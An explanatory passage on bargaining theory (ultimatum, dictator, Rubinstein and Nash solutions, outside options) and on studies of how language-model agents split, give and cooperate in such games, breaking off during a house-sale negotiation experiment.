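# How Language-Model Agents Behave in Unequal Bargaining, Ultimatum Games and Shared-Resource Simulations

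## What are these games, and what makes one side stronger?

Bargaining games are simplified models of negotiations such as the sale of a used car. If the seller would accept as little as 6,000 and the buyer would pay up to 10,000, both gain from any price in between, but a higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller. Economists have analysed such situations with formal games since John Nash's work of 1950, and since the early 1980s they have paid volunteers to play them in laboratories. More recently, researchers have had language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games. Researchers call a language model an agent when it acts over many steps towards a goal instead of answering a single question.

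The two sides divide the surplus, which is the total gain that an agreement creates over what both would have without it. In the car sale the surplus is 4,000. At a price of 9,000, the seller gains 3,000 and the buyer 1,000, so the seller's surplus share is 75 percent. Now suppose that a neighbour has already offered the seller 8,500. The surplus from selling to the original buyer shrinks to 1,500, and the same price gives the seller only 500 of it, a third. The price that looked greedy now looks rather modest, so judging how a stronger party behaves requires knowing what it could have had without the deal.

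### How a language model becomes a player

A language model's input and output are text, so the experimenter has to describe the whole game in writing. The prompt gives the model's role, the rules, the value of each outcome to the model, and the history so far. The model returns an offer, an acceptance or a message. An ordinary program then checks the reply against the rules, adds it to the history and sends the updated text to the other player. That player may be another model, a person or a script with a fixed strategy. The model has access to earlier turns only because the program includes them in each new prompt. If one model plays every role, the experiment is called self-play.

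Offers can be hard to identify in free text. A seller who writes that similar items sold for 80 may be making an offer, citing the market or just talking. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by giving the models separate commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message, so messages are never binding. Each player in their game has a private reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. The prices between these two limits form the zone of possible agreement. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, no zone exists and the right result is no deal.

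Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, kept the conversation looser. They adapted cases from business-school negotiation courses, gave each side private instructions, and let the two exchange free messages for up to six rounds. Both sides then file the agreed terms in a fixed format, and a formula converts the terms into points. Without an agreement each side receives its outside option, which is what a party gets if no agreement comes about. (Negotiation textbooks call the best such option a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".)

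A language model can't spend the points it wins, whereas a volunteer in a laboratory usually keeps the money. How hard a model pursues its score depends on its training and on the wording of the prompt. A model told to maximise profit plays differently from one told to find a fair deal, even when the payoffs are the same.

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum. The other player, the responder, can accept or reject the split, and if they reject it, both players get nothing. The proposer makes only one offer, and the responder can't make a counter-offer.

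A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, because rejection pays zero. A proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount possible. Osborne's lecture slides, *ECO2030* (2018), show that if the sum is perfectly divisible, the proposer keeps all of it and the responder, who would gain nothing by refusing, agrees. This is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing at any point, including points that play never reaches. This condition rules out bluffs. A responder may threaten to reject anything under 40 percent, but would lose 10 percent of the sum by rejecting an offer of 10 percent.

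People play differently. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4 percent of the sum, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. Average offers in individual studies ranged from 26 percent among participants in Peru to 51 percent in a small Japanese sample. The share offered was less than 6 percentage points lower at the largest stake in the data than at the smallest, measured relative to national income, though responders rejected offers less often when more money was involved. The analysis excluded all studies with hypothetical money, so its averages describe people playing for cash and are an imperfect baseline for a model playing for points.

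Offers also follow a fairly regular pattern that averages don't show. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues, 2018) summarises it from earlier experiments. Hardly anyone offers more than half, and the vast majority of offers are between 30 and 50 percent. Almost none are below 20 percent, and responders are very likely to reject an offer below 25 percent.

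An offer of 40 percent does not show that the proposer is generous. Suppose that half of responders accept 20 percent and 19 in 20 accept 40 percent (invented but plausible figures). With 100 to divide, offering 20 earns the proposer 80 half the time, or 40 on average. Offering 40 earns 60 nearly always, or 57 on average, so a proposer with no concern for the other player would offer 40.

The dictator game removes this motive because one player divides a sum and the other has no say. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments, dictators gave away about 28 percent on average. Compared with the 40 percent in ultimatum games, this suggests that roughly 12 points of the usual offer come from fear of rejection and the rest from generosity, or at least from a wish to look decent. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different studies with different participants.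 Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the games directly in 1994 and found significantly larger offers in the ultimatum game.

The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers varies with who is playing. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis covering 96 observations of ultimatum games and 144 of dictator games, found it harder to establish any difference in less economically developed countries. The gap also varies between individuals. Capraro and colleagues had online workers in the United States play both an ultimatum game over 40 cents and a version of the dictator game. About a fifth of them split the money equally when the other player could refuse and kept everything when the other player could not, so their ultimatum offers alone would have made them look fair-minded.

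### Alternating offers and patience

Most real bargaining allows a counter-offer, and a single counter-offer is enough to reverse the ultimatum result. If the responder can reject the first offer and make a final one of its own, and waiting doesn't reduce the value of a deal, the responder in theory takes everything, because the advantage comes from making the last offer rather than the first.

A sum is usually worth less to a player who has to wait for it. Game theorists represent this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A player with δ = 0.8 values 100 in the next round as much as 80 now. In the two-round game, the second player can get the whole sum by waiting, but with a discount factor of δ2, that is worth only a fraction δ2 of the sum to it today. The first player therefore offers δ2 and keeps 1 − δ2.

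Ariel Rubinstein solved the version without a final round in 1982. The players take turns making offers until one accepts. Call the first player's share x when it proposes, and y when the other player proposes. Each proposer offers just enough that the other gains nothing by waiting for its own turn:

- When player 2 proposes, player 1 must get what it would be worth to wait one round and collect x, so y = δ1x.
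- When player 1 proposes, player 2 gets 1 − x, and this must equal the discounted value of waiting to collect 1 − y, so 1 − x = δ2(1 − y).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

With δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71 of the sum, and player 2 gets about 0.29. If player 2 makes the first offer instead, player 1 still gets about 0.64. Going first therefore adds about 7 percentage points to player 1's share, and most of player 1's advantage comes from patience. If both players have a δ of 0.9, they split the sum about 53 to 47 in favour of whoever goes first, and the split approaches 50 to 50 as both become more patient. In all these cases the first offer is accepted and the bargaining ends immediately.

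Rubinstein's result is sensitive to how delay is penalized and how finely the surplus can be divided. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the theory, considers players who each pay a fixed fee per round instead of losing a percentage. If the opening player's fee is even slightly lower, it takes the entire surplus. If its fee is higher, it gets only an amount equal to its opponent's fee. The survey also shows that if two equally patient players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Experiments with language models often use round numbers and no penalty for delay, so Rubinstein's formula makes no sharp prediction for them unless the prompt gives the agents a reason to agree quickly.

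### What is a better outside option worth?

Theory gives two very different answers here. For example, players A and B might bargain over a sum of 100, with outside options of 40 for A and 10 for B.

The older answer is the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If A receives x, A gains x − 40 and B gains (100 − x) − 10, so the quantity to maximise is (x − 40)(90 − x). The product peaks where the two gains are equal, at x = 65. A gets 65 and B gets 35. Put more simply, each side first receives its outside option, which uses up 50, and the two then halve the remaining 50. (The halving assumes that each player values every unit of money equally. Nash's general solution also allows for attitudes to risk.)

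The rival answer is the outside-option principle, which holds that A's option matters only when it exceeds what A would get without it. Suppose two equally patient players would each expect about 50 if they kept negotiating, and A can get 40 by leaving. If A demands 65 and threatens to leave, B has no reason to give way, because leaving would hurt A, so the split stays at about 50 to 50. If A could get 60 by leaving, the threat would be credible, and B would have to concede 60, but no more, to keep A from leaving. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared the two predictions in the laboratory and found that the outside-option principle performed well against the conventional method of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula.

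| Outside options of A and B | Nash solution | Outside-option principle | A's surplus share under the principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 50% |
| 20 and 10 | 55 to 45 | 50 to 50 | 43% |
| 40 and 10 | 65 to 35 | 50 to 50 | 20% |
| 60 and 10 | 75 to 25 | 60 to 40 | 0% |

Under the principle, A's share of the surplus (last column) shrinks as its outside option improves, even though A's money stays the same or rises. This is because a growing part of that money is what A could have had elsewhere. Under the Nash solution, each side always gets half the surplus.

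Which answer applies depends on how talks fail. The principle assumes that a player leaves by choice, and nobody chooses a worse payoff. Osborne contrasts this with a game in which every refusal carries a small risk that something outside the players' control ends the talks and leaves both with their fallback payoffs. A's 40 then matters even though A would never leave voluntarily, because A has less to fear from a breakdown than B does. As the risk per round shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the 65 to 35 split. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) concludes more generally that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution if the economist picks the right disagreement point.

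A fixed deadline can favor whoever makes the last offer. If both sides know the options and the rules allow one final binding offer, the side making it is in an ultimatum game where the other side's option sets the least it should accept. B could offer A just over 40 and keep nearly 60, while A in the same position could offer B just over 10 and keep nearly 90. Many negotiation experiments limit the number of rounds, so the order of moves can matter as much as the options themselves.

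An even split is therefore hard to interpret. A player that settles for 50 when its outside option is worth 40 may have overlooked its advantage, been generous, or reasoned correctly that its threat to leave was not credible. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to test outside options worth less than half the total and more than half. A player that reasons correctly about its threat should not react when the option rises from 20 to 40, but should insist on 60 once the option is worth 60.

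Binmore and colleagues note in their survey that the outside option principle relies on a player hearing the other's offer before leaving. If a player can leave right after the opponent refuses its offer, there are several equilibria, including some in which the threat to leave works. The principle can also fail when the outside option is itself a negotiation. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) study a seller facing two buyers. If one buyer values the good at 100 and the other at 60, the principle predicts a price of 60 between patient players, but Abreu and Manea show that prices anywhere from 50 to 100 are possible in equilibrium. Low prices arise when everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed round, which removes the competition between buyers. High prices arise when the buyer with the higher valuation fears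 that refusing an offer will bring a long delay. Stating the outside option as a fixed number in the prompt avoids this problem but makes the game less like a real market.

### The commons

In the last game, players draw on a commons instead of making offers. A commons is a shared resource that regrows if the group takes little enough and collapses if it takes too much. For example, suppose four boats fish a lake that holds up to 120 tonnes of fish. Whatever remains at the end of a season doubles by the next, up to that limit. The boats can take 60 tonnes each season, 15 per boat, indefinitely.

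Now suppose one boat takes 20 tonnes instead of 15. The 55 tonnes left in the lake grow back to 110, and the group must take 10 tonnes less next season to restore the full stock. If all four boats share that cut equally, the greedy boat gains 5 tonnes and loses 2.5, so it ends up 2.5 tonnes ahead while the group is 5 tonnes worse off. If all four boats reason this way and take 20 each, the stock grows back to only 80. Even if they then return to the old total of 60, the stock falls to 40 the season after, and trying to take 60 again empties the lake.

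The shared-resource game isolates restraint over time. Giving away 10 in a dictator game leaves the total unchanged, but leaving 10 tonnes of fish in a shared lake can increase it. The player who held back may get little of that gain. If players know which season is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it, because any fish left in the lake are of no further use to anyone in the game.

When all the boats are equal, everyone faces the same temptation. Researchers can also make the commons unequal by letting one player choose last, after seeing what the others have left, as in the "bosses and kings" experiment with human players, or by letting one player set the others' quotas.

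### Strength, and what a strong player can do with it

The games contain six sources of strength, and an experiment may combine several of them without intending to.

- An outside option protects a player from a bad deal. Its effect on a good deal depends on whether leaving would be credible.
- Patience, or a lower cost of delay, lets a player refuse an offer that its opponent could not afford to refuse.
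- The last move lets a player turn its final offer into an ultimatum. A veto lets a player destroy the deal, which matters only as far as others believe that it would.
- Information about the other side's reservation price shows a player how far it can push. A seller who knows that the buyer will pay 100 can ask for 99, while a seller who is guessing may ask for 110 and lose the sale. If both limits are private, some worthwhile deals fail even between skilled players. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that no voluntary trading procedure that pays for itself can avoid such losses in general.
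- Capability means being better at the game itself: calculating, persuading, noticing what the other side wants. Classical theory has little to offer on this point, because Nash assumed from the outset that the players were "equal in bargaining skill".
- Control of a resource lets one player decide what remains for everyone else, whether or not they agree.

A player extracts when it uses a stronger position to take more than an equal share of the surplus. It shares when it leaves the other side more than the minimum that side would accept. It cooperates when it gives up an immediate gain to increase the group's total. In the example with options of 40 and 10, A extracts if it takes more than 65, even though 65 is already well over half of the sum. At a split of 80 to 20, A both extracts and shares, because it takes 80 percent of the surplus but leaves B 10 more than B could get elsewhere.

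These definitions describe outcomes, not motives. They also depend on the responder, because the amount "needed to get its agreement" varies. If the responder is a program that accepts any positive sum, an offer of 30 percent is far more than it requires and counts as sharing. If the responder is a person who would reject anything lower, 30 percent is the least the proposer could offer and still get agreement.

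## What do language models offer, give away and refuse?

In an early ultimatum experiment, language models predicted what people would do instead of playing for themselves. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) wrote the start of a laboratory record in which a participant, known only by a title and a surname, receives an offer. They then compared how likely the model was to continue the text with an acceptance or a rejection, for different names and amounts. The largest of the OpenAI models they tested reproduced the results of experiments with people, and the smaller ones did so less faithfully.

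Predicting what people give in the dictator game is still hard, even for much newer models. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a model is given a person's choices in other games and predicts what that person did in a new one. For ultimatum proposers, the average error was 12.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 24.4 for the small model Qwen3-4B. For dictators, the errors were nearly the same, at 21.2 and 22.0. A plausible reason is that fear of rejection pushes most ultimatum offers into a narrow range, while dictators have no rejection to fear.

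Researchers can infer little about how much a model would give from how well it predicts what people give. To measure the model's own giving, they have to prompt it to play the game as a participant.

### Gifts when nobody can refuse

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared standard and reasoning models from four developers. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering. Each model played six single-round games 100 times each. The prompts gave the rules and payoffs but no goal, and described preferable strategies, trust and future interaction as uncertain.

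In the dictator game, the model has 100 points to divide. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each have 100 points, which they either keep or give to the other player, who receives double. In the public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four.

| Model | Average dictator gift, out of 100 points | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma, out of 100 trials | Contributed in the public goods game, out of 100 trials |
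| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1 | 96 | 93 |

All four standard models gave away far more than the 28 percent that people give on average, and three of them gave nearly half. Every reasoning model gave less than the standard model from the same developer.

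o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gave less in different ways. o1 gave nothing in 16 of its 100 trials. It apparently behaved like GPT-4o in the other 84 and gave half, which would produce exactly its mean of 42.0 and standard deviation of 18.3. DeepSeek-R1 gave about 28 points nearly every time, with a standard deviation of only 4.2. This was less than V3 gave but matches the human average, although people vary more and some keep everything.

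DeepSeek-V3 gave its partner nearly half in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, where the partner would have received twice what the model gave. A player who simply cared about the other's points would give more readily when the gift is doubled. A model's giving in the dictator game is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when giving increases the total.

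### What reasoning changes

The paired models differ in more than reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that December, and Li and Shirado had to assume that they share the same foundations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers the cleanest comparison because extended thinking is a setting on the same model. Switching it on clearly lowered the dictator gift, from 41 to 32 points, but reduced contributions to the public good only from 99 to 93. Other differences in how OpenAI trained GPT-4o and o1 may therefore explain much of the drop from 96 to 20 between them.

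Li and Shirado also added reasoning to a single model by having GPT-4o write out a fixed number of steps before choosing in the public goods game. Without the steps, it contributed in 96 percent of trials. With five or six steps the rate fell by about 60 percent, and with fifteen it was 33 percent. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect, though such a prompt may also suggest that the first answer was wrong.

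In one of the five-step reasoning chains, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and finished with a step about uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. Nobody had told it that its objective was its own score. A model needs some measure to compare outcomes step by step, and the points in the prompt are the obvious one.

Other experiments fit this explanation. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models with thinking switched on maximise expected gains by default when the prompt sets no explicit goal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which agents could help one another without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 still used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its reasoning, and GPT-5-mini proposed swapping pieces of information, although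 the task had no market and no prices. The stated reasoning may justify a choice after the fact rather than cause it, but it suggests that these models treated a shared task as bargaining.

However, a large drop in cooperation after a prompt change is not enough to show that reasoning caused it. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. But listing the two options in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points, even though the order gives no information about the game.

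Choices in the dictator and ultimatum games can also depend on how the game is described. For *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many versions of each game with identical payoffs but different descriptions. They fitted a simple model to a language model's choices in some versions and used it to predict the language model's choices in another. The predictions were often worse than those of a model fitted directly to the new version. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the problem on average but not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1's behaviour carried over to new versions better than that of the standard models. A reasoning model may therefore give less, but its giving may be more predictable. Li and Shirado used one English wording per game, so their exact percentages deserve less weight than the direction of the change.

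### How calculating players win inside a group and lose as a group

The public goods game has the same conflict between individual and group gain as the shared lake. When a player contributes 100 points, the amount doubles to 200 and each of the four players receives 50, so the contributor loses 50 and the other three gain 50 each. The table gives the earnings from one round.

| Number of players who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each player who keeps its points earns | Group total |
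| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 200 | – | 800 |
| 3 | 150 | 250 | 700 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| 0 | – | 100 | 400 |

In any mixed group, a player who keeps its points earns 100 more than one who contributes. A contributor who switches to keeping gains 50 points, but the group loses 100. A player earns the most, 250 points, by being the only one who keeps. If everyone keeps, each player ends up with 100 points instead of the 200 they would each get if everyone contributed.

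Li and Shirado let this play out over ten rounds. They formed groups of four from every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, ran each mix 100 times, and did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat. Groups of four GPT-4o players kept contributing at an extremely high rate and gained 3,932 points on average. Groups of four o1 players contributed about 20 percent of the time and gained 740. (These totals appear to count what the group gained beyond its endowments. Four steady contributors gain 400 a round, so the maximum would be 4,000.)

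In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. This advantage depended on GPT-4o's contributions, which fell over time. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o's contribution rate started at 95 percent and o1's at 20 percent, and the group's overall rate settled below 50 percent. o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline. Groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

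The small endowments probably made the gap larger. In preliminary trials, o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more points, so Li and Shirado kept the endowments minimal to isolate the effect of repetition. The groups also could not punish players who kept their points, although later experiments have found reasoning models free-riding even where punishment is possible.

### Offers and refusals

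Li and Shirado had models play only the responder in an ultimatum game, naming the smallest offer out of 100 points that they would accept. The results table labels this an acceptance rate, but a value of 0.10 means a minimum of 10 points, not acceptance of one offer in ten. The average minimum was lower for the reasoning model than for the standard model at OpenAI (6.8 points for o1, 10.0 for GPT-4o) and Google (7.6 and 9.2). It was higher for the reasoning model at DeepSeek (21.9 for R1, 10.0 for V3), and it also rose when Claude used extended thinking.

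People are very likely to reject offers below 25 percent, so all six of these OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models were more willing than people to accept low offers. GPT-4o would offer half of what it controls and accept a tenth of what someone else controls. In this pairing, an equal offer counts as sharing because it gives the responder about 40 percentage points more than the minimum it would accept.

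In another of the games, GPT-4o punished unfairness toward others much more often than unfairness toward itself. It could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had just taken points from a third participant, and it did so in 98 of 100 trials. When its own partner had kept their points while GPT-4o gave, it punished them only 13 times. o1 punished 59 times in the first case and 4 in the second.

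Bin Tareaf's experiment tested twelve models in both roles. Their average ultimatum offers ranged from 20 to 60 percent of the sum, and only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average of 40 percent. The only reasoning model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, made the lowest offer, 20 percent. But Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B, the latter with its thinking mode switched off, both offered 22 percent, so a low offer does not indicate reasoning. Model size did not explain the offers either, since the Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters all offered about half. In the dictator game, no model came within 5 percentage points of the human average by the study's statistical test.

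The models' offers seem much less related than people's to what a responder would accept. When Bin Tareaf presented a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 percent, Qwen3-8B accepted every one and Gemma-2 refused almost all. Yet both offered 22 percent as proposers. Two copies of Qwen3-8B would reach a deal that heavily favours the proposer, while two copies of Gemma-2 would usually end up with nothing.

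Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, offered 47 percent in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game and gave away an average of 46.4 percent in the dictator game in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). People's averages differ by about 12 points between the two games. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough and the near match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from a model that splits sums roughly in half whether or not the other side can refuse.

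Bin Tareaf then changed the payoffs so that a responder who refused received 40 points. A responder who wants points should now refuse any offer below 40. Only the small R1 model did so reliably. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, even 10 points. Qwen3-32B refused offers below around a third of the sum, close to where people often refuse, so it turned down 30 but accepted 33 and 37.

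The sample included only one reasoning model, with fewer runs than the others, so these results can't establish that reasoning made the difference. They do suggest an explanation of the earlier results that relies less on greed. A model that works out the payoffs may give less when giving lowers its own payoff and refuse more when refusing raises it.

### Instructions to be greedy, fair or selfless

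Developers can also tell a model how to behave. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned agents a greedy, fair or selfless outlook and had them divide 10 dollars. They tested all nine pairings of outlooks on six models, in 2,700 games. Unlike in the standard ultimatum game, a refusal led to another proposal, for up to five rounds. Both sides got nothing only if they still had no deal at the end, so the responder could refuse an early offer without penalty.

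Two fair agents always reached a deal. Greedy proposers chose a strategy labelled greedy or very greedy for 896 of 899 opening proposals, but their deals gave them only 60 to 64 percent of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70 percent and suspect that training models to be cooperative keeps them from getting more. This is possible, but they did not test versions of the models from before that training. Their 70 percent also describes an opening proposal, and a proposer that makes any concessions over five rounds will end up with less than it first proposed.

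Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in the dictator game, which involves no bargaining. They changed a single word in the prompt, telling Llama-3.1-8B that it was either generous or selfish. Without a description, the model already gave 46.4 percent, close to an even split, and "generous" raised that only to 49.1 percent. "Selfish" cut the gift by about half, to 22.1 percent, but did not eliminate it.

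Yadav and colleagues also varied the agents' reasoning instructions. Some prompts asked for general step-by-step reasoning, and some gave no reasoning instruction. Others asked the agent to write down its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe and want "theory of mind". Compared with step-by-step reasoning, modelling the other player brought opening proposals $0.16 closer to the expected range. Giving no reasoning instruction brought them $0.14 closer, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from dropping the step-by-step instruction. For responders, modelling both players brought accepted offers $0.25 closer to expectations, while giving no reasoning instruction moved them about $0.25 further away.

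Most of these differences between reasoning methods disappeared when Yadav and colleagues accounted for games from the same set-up not being independent observations, but the effects of the assigned outlook largely remained. In this game, whether a proposer is told to be greedy or fair therefore predicts its play better than whether it is told to consider the other side.

#### What happens inside the model

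Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the generosity using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, some with a recognisable meaning. They selected the 2,048 features most strongly associated with the difference between the generous and the selfish prompt. Then they ran the generous prompt but replaced the values of some features with those from the selfish run. If a feature accompanies generosity without causing it, replacing its value should leave the gift unchanged.

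Replacing features that are also more active in multi-step reasoning tasks reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, while replacing those more active in quick, associative judgements reduced it by only 1.0 point. Most of the features linked to fairness, which were associated with words such as "split" and "equal", belonged to the reasoning group. Features linked to self-interest appeared in both groups.

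This fits badly with the idea that models are kind by reflex and selfish on reflection. In Llama-3.1-8B, the machinery for fairness overlaps with the machinery for deliberate problem-solving. (Llama-3.1-8B does not write out its reasoning unless prompted, so the result concerns what the model represents internally, not what happens over a long chain of reasoning.)

Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a single direction and pushed the model's internal activity along it. Pushing towards generosity raised the model's dictator gifts, its ultimatum offers and the smallest offer it would accept as a responder. Pushing the other way lowered all three. The same push barely changed the model's answers to three numerical reasoning puzzles, so it did not simply change the size of the numbers in the output. The direction looks more like a preference for equal splits than like kindness,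 because a preference for equal splits would raise both the model's offers and the minimum it accepts, while concern only for the other player's welfare would lower that minimum.

### Has the effect of reasoning lasted?

Results from 2026 do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games and calculated a cooperation rate from ten of the games, including prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Three comparisons pair a standard model with either its thinking version or a reasoning model from the same developer.

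| Developer and models | Cooperation without thinking | Cooperation with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The differences for Claude and Gemini are within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's is the opposite of what the theory predicts. These results do not refute Li and Shirado, whose games lasted a single round, while most of Affonso's ran for ten. Affonso's prompts included the full history, so the other player could retaliate. That gives a model that calculates carefully a reason to cooperate, which it lacks in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Affonso's cooperation rate also leaves out the dictator game, where Li and Shirado found that reasoning reduced giving in all four families. The most defensible conclusion is that reasoning reduced one-off giving in the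 models of 2024 and early 2025, but that the effect does not generally carry over to repeated play.

The same model can cooperate at very different rates in different studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study, but only 8.3 percent of the time in Affonso's. Affonso's game was repeated, but that can't account for the gap, because the model cooperated just 12.8 percent of the time in the first round, before the other player had done anything. The word "give" may explain much of the gap, since Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner, whereas Affonso labelled the choices with arbitrary letters and listed the payoffs.

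Affonso found that cooperation varied much more between developers and model versions than between thinking and standard modes. Four Claude Sonnet and Opus models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4 percent. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent in version 2.0 to 56.8 percent in version 3. The figures for the larger models are less certain because Affonso ran only one trial of them per combination of game and opponent.

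In the ultimatum game, Claude models offered 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In Affonso's data, a cooperative model was not necessarily an easy opponent in a negotiation. When two players simultaneously demanded shares of a sum, average demands fell between 32 and 51 percent and did not depend on how cooperative the model was in other games.

The newer reasoning models also appear to understand the games better. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with the newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 over 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. As a check, the study included a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The newer models cooperated almost uniformly in this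 game, unlike the older ones. The older models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore partly reflect a poor grasp of the payoffs, so it is a doubtful standard for judging generosity. De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations also differ in training data, size and safety training, so reasoning alone may not explain the change.

In the last round of a game with a known end, players have no retaliation to fear, just as they have no rejection to fear in the dictator game. De Melo and colleagues found that the newer models differed in this situation, with some cooperating to the end and others systematically defecting in the final round.

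In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 looked like similar partners through the first nine rounds but diverged in the last. Gemini cooperated 54.1 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, while Claude's rate went from 55.6 percent to 56.9 percent.

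## Do models make use of a better outside option?

In the games so far, one side was stronger because the rules let it decide alone or make the only offer. Negotiators are more often stronger because they have an alternative, such as a second buyer, or because they can wait. These advantages help only if the negotiator uses them. A seller with a second buyer, for example, has to ask for more or refuse offers that a desperate seller would take.

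An early result suggested that models handle this well. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a price, with the seller going first, and reported that the prices matched Rubinstein's formula. The prompts contained no discount factors. Deng and colleagues told both copies to be patient, or told both that they were busy and wanted to close the deal quickly, and then worked out which discount factor, δ, would have produced the average price. For two equally patient players, the formula gives the first mover a share of 1/(1 + δ). The impatient copies agreed on prices that gave the seller about 78 percent of the surplus, which implies a δ of about 0.28. The patient copies gave the seller 63 percent, which implies 0.59.

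This match is weak evidence for the formula, because any seller's share between 50 and 100 percent fits some discount factor. The formula also predicts that the seller's share stays the same as the surplus grows, which could have proved false. The share did stay roughly constant once the buyer's value was at least twice the seller's cost. Deng and colleagues never varied an outside option.

### The house sale

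Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied the outside option in *LLM Rationalis?* and concluded that models ignore leverage. In their game, a buyer and a seller negotiate over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer can pay no more than $235,000, so the surplus is $10,000 and an equal split means a price of $230,000. Four small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and the reasoning model o4-mini) each played 100 negotiations against copies of themselves.

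When neither side had an advantage, people in an earlier experiment with the same house settled at a median of $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole surplus. o4-mini settled at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

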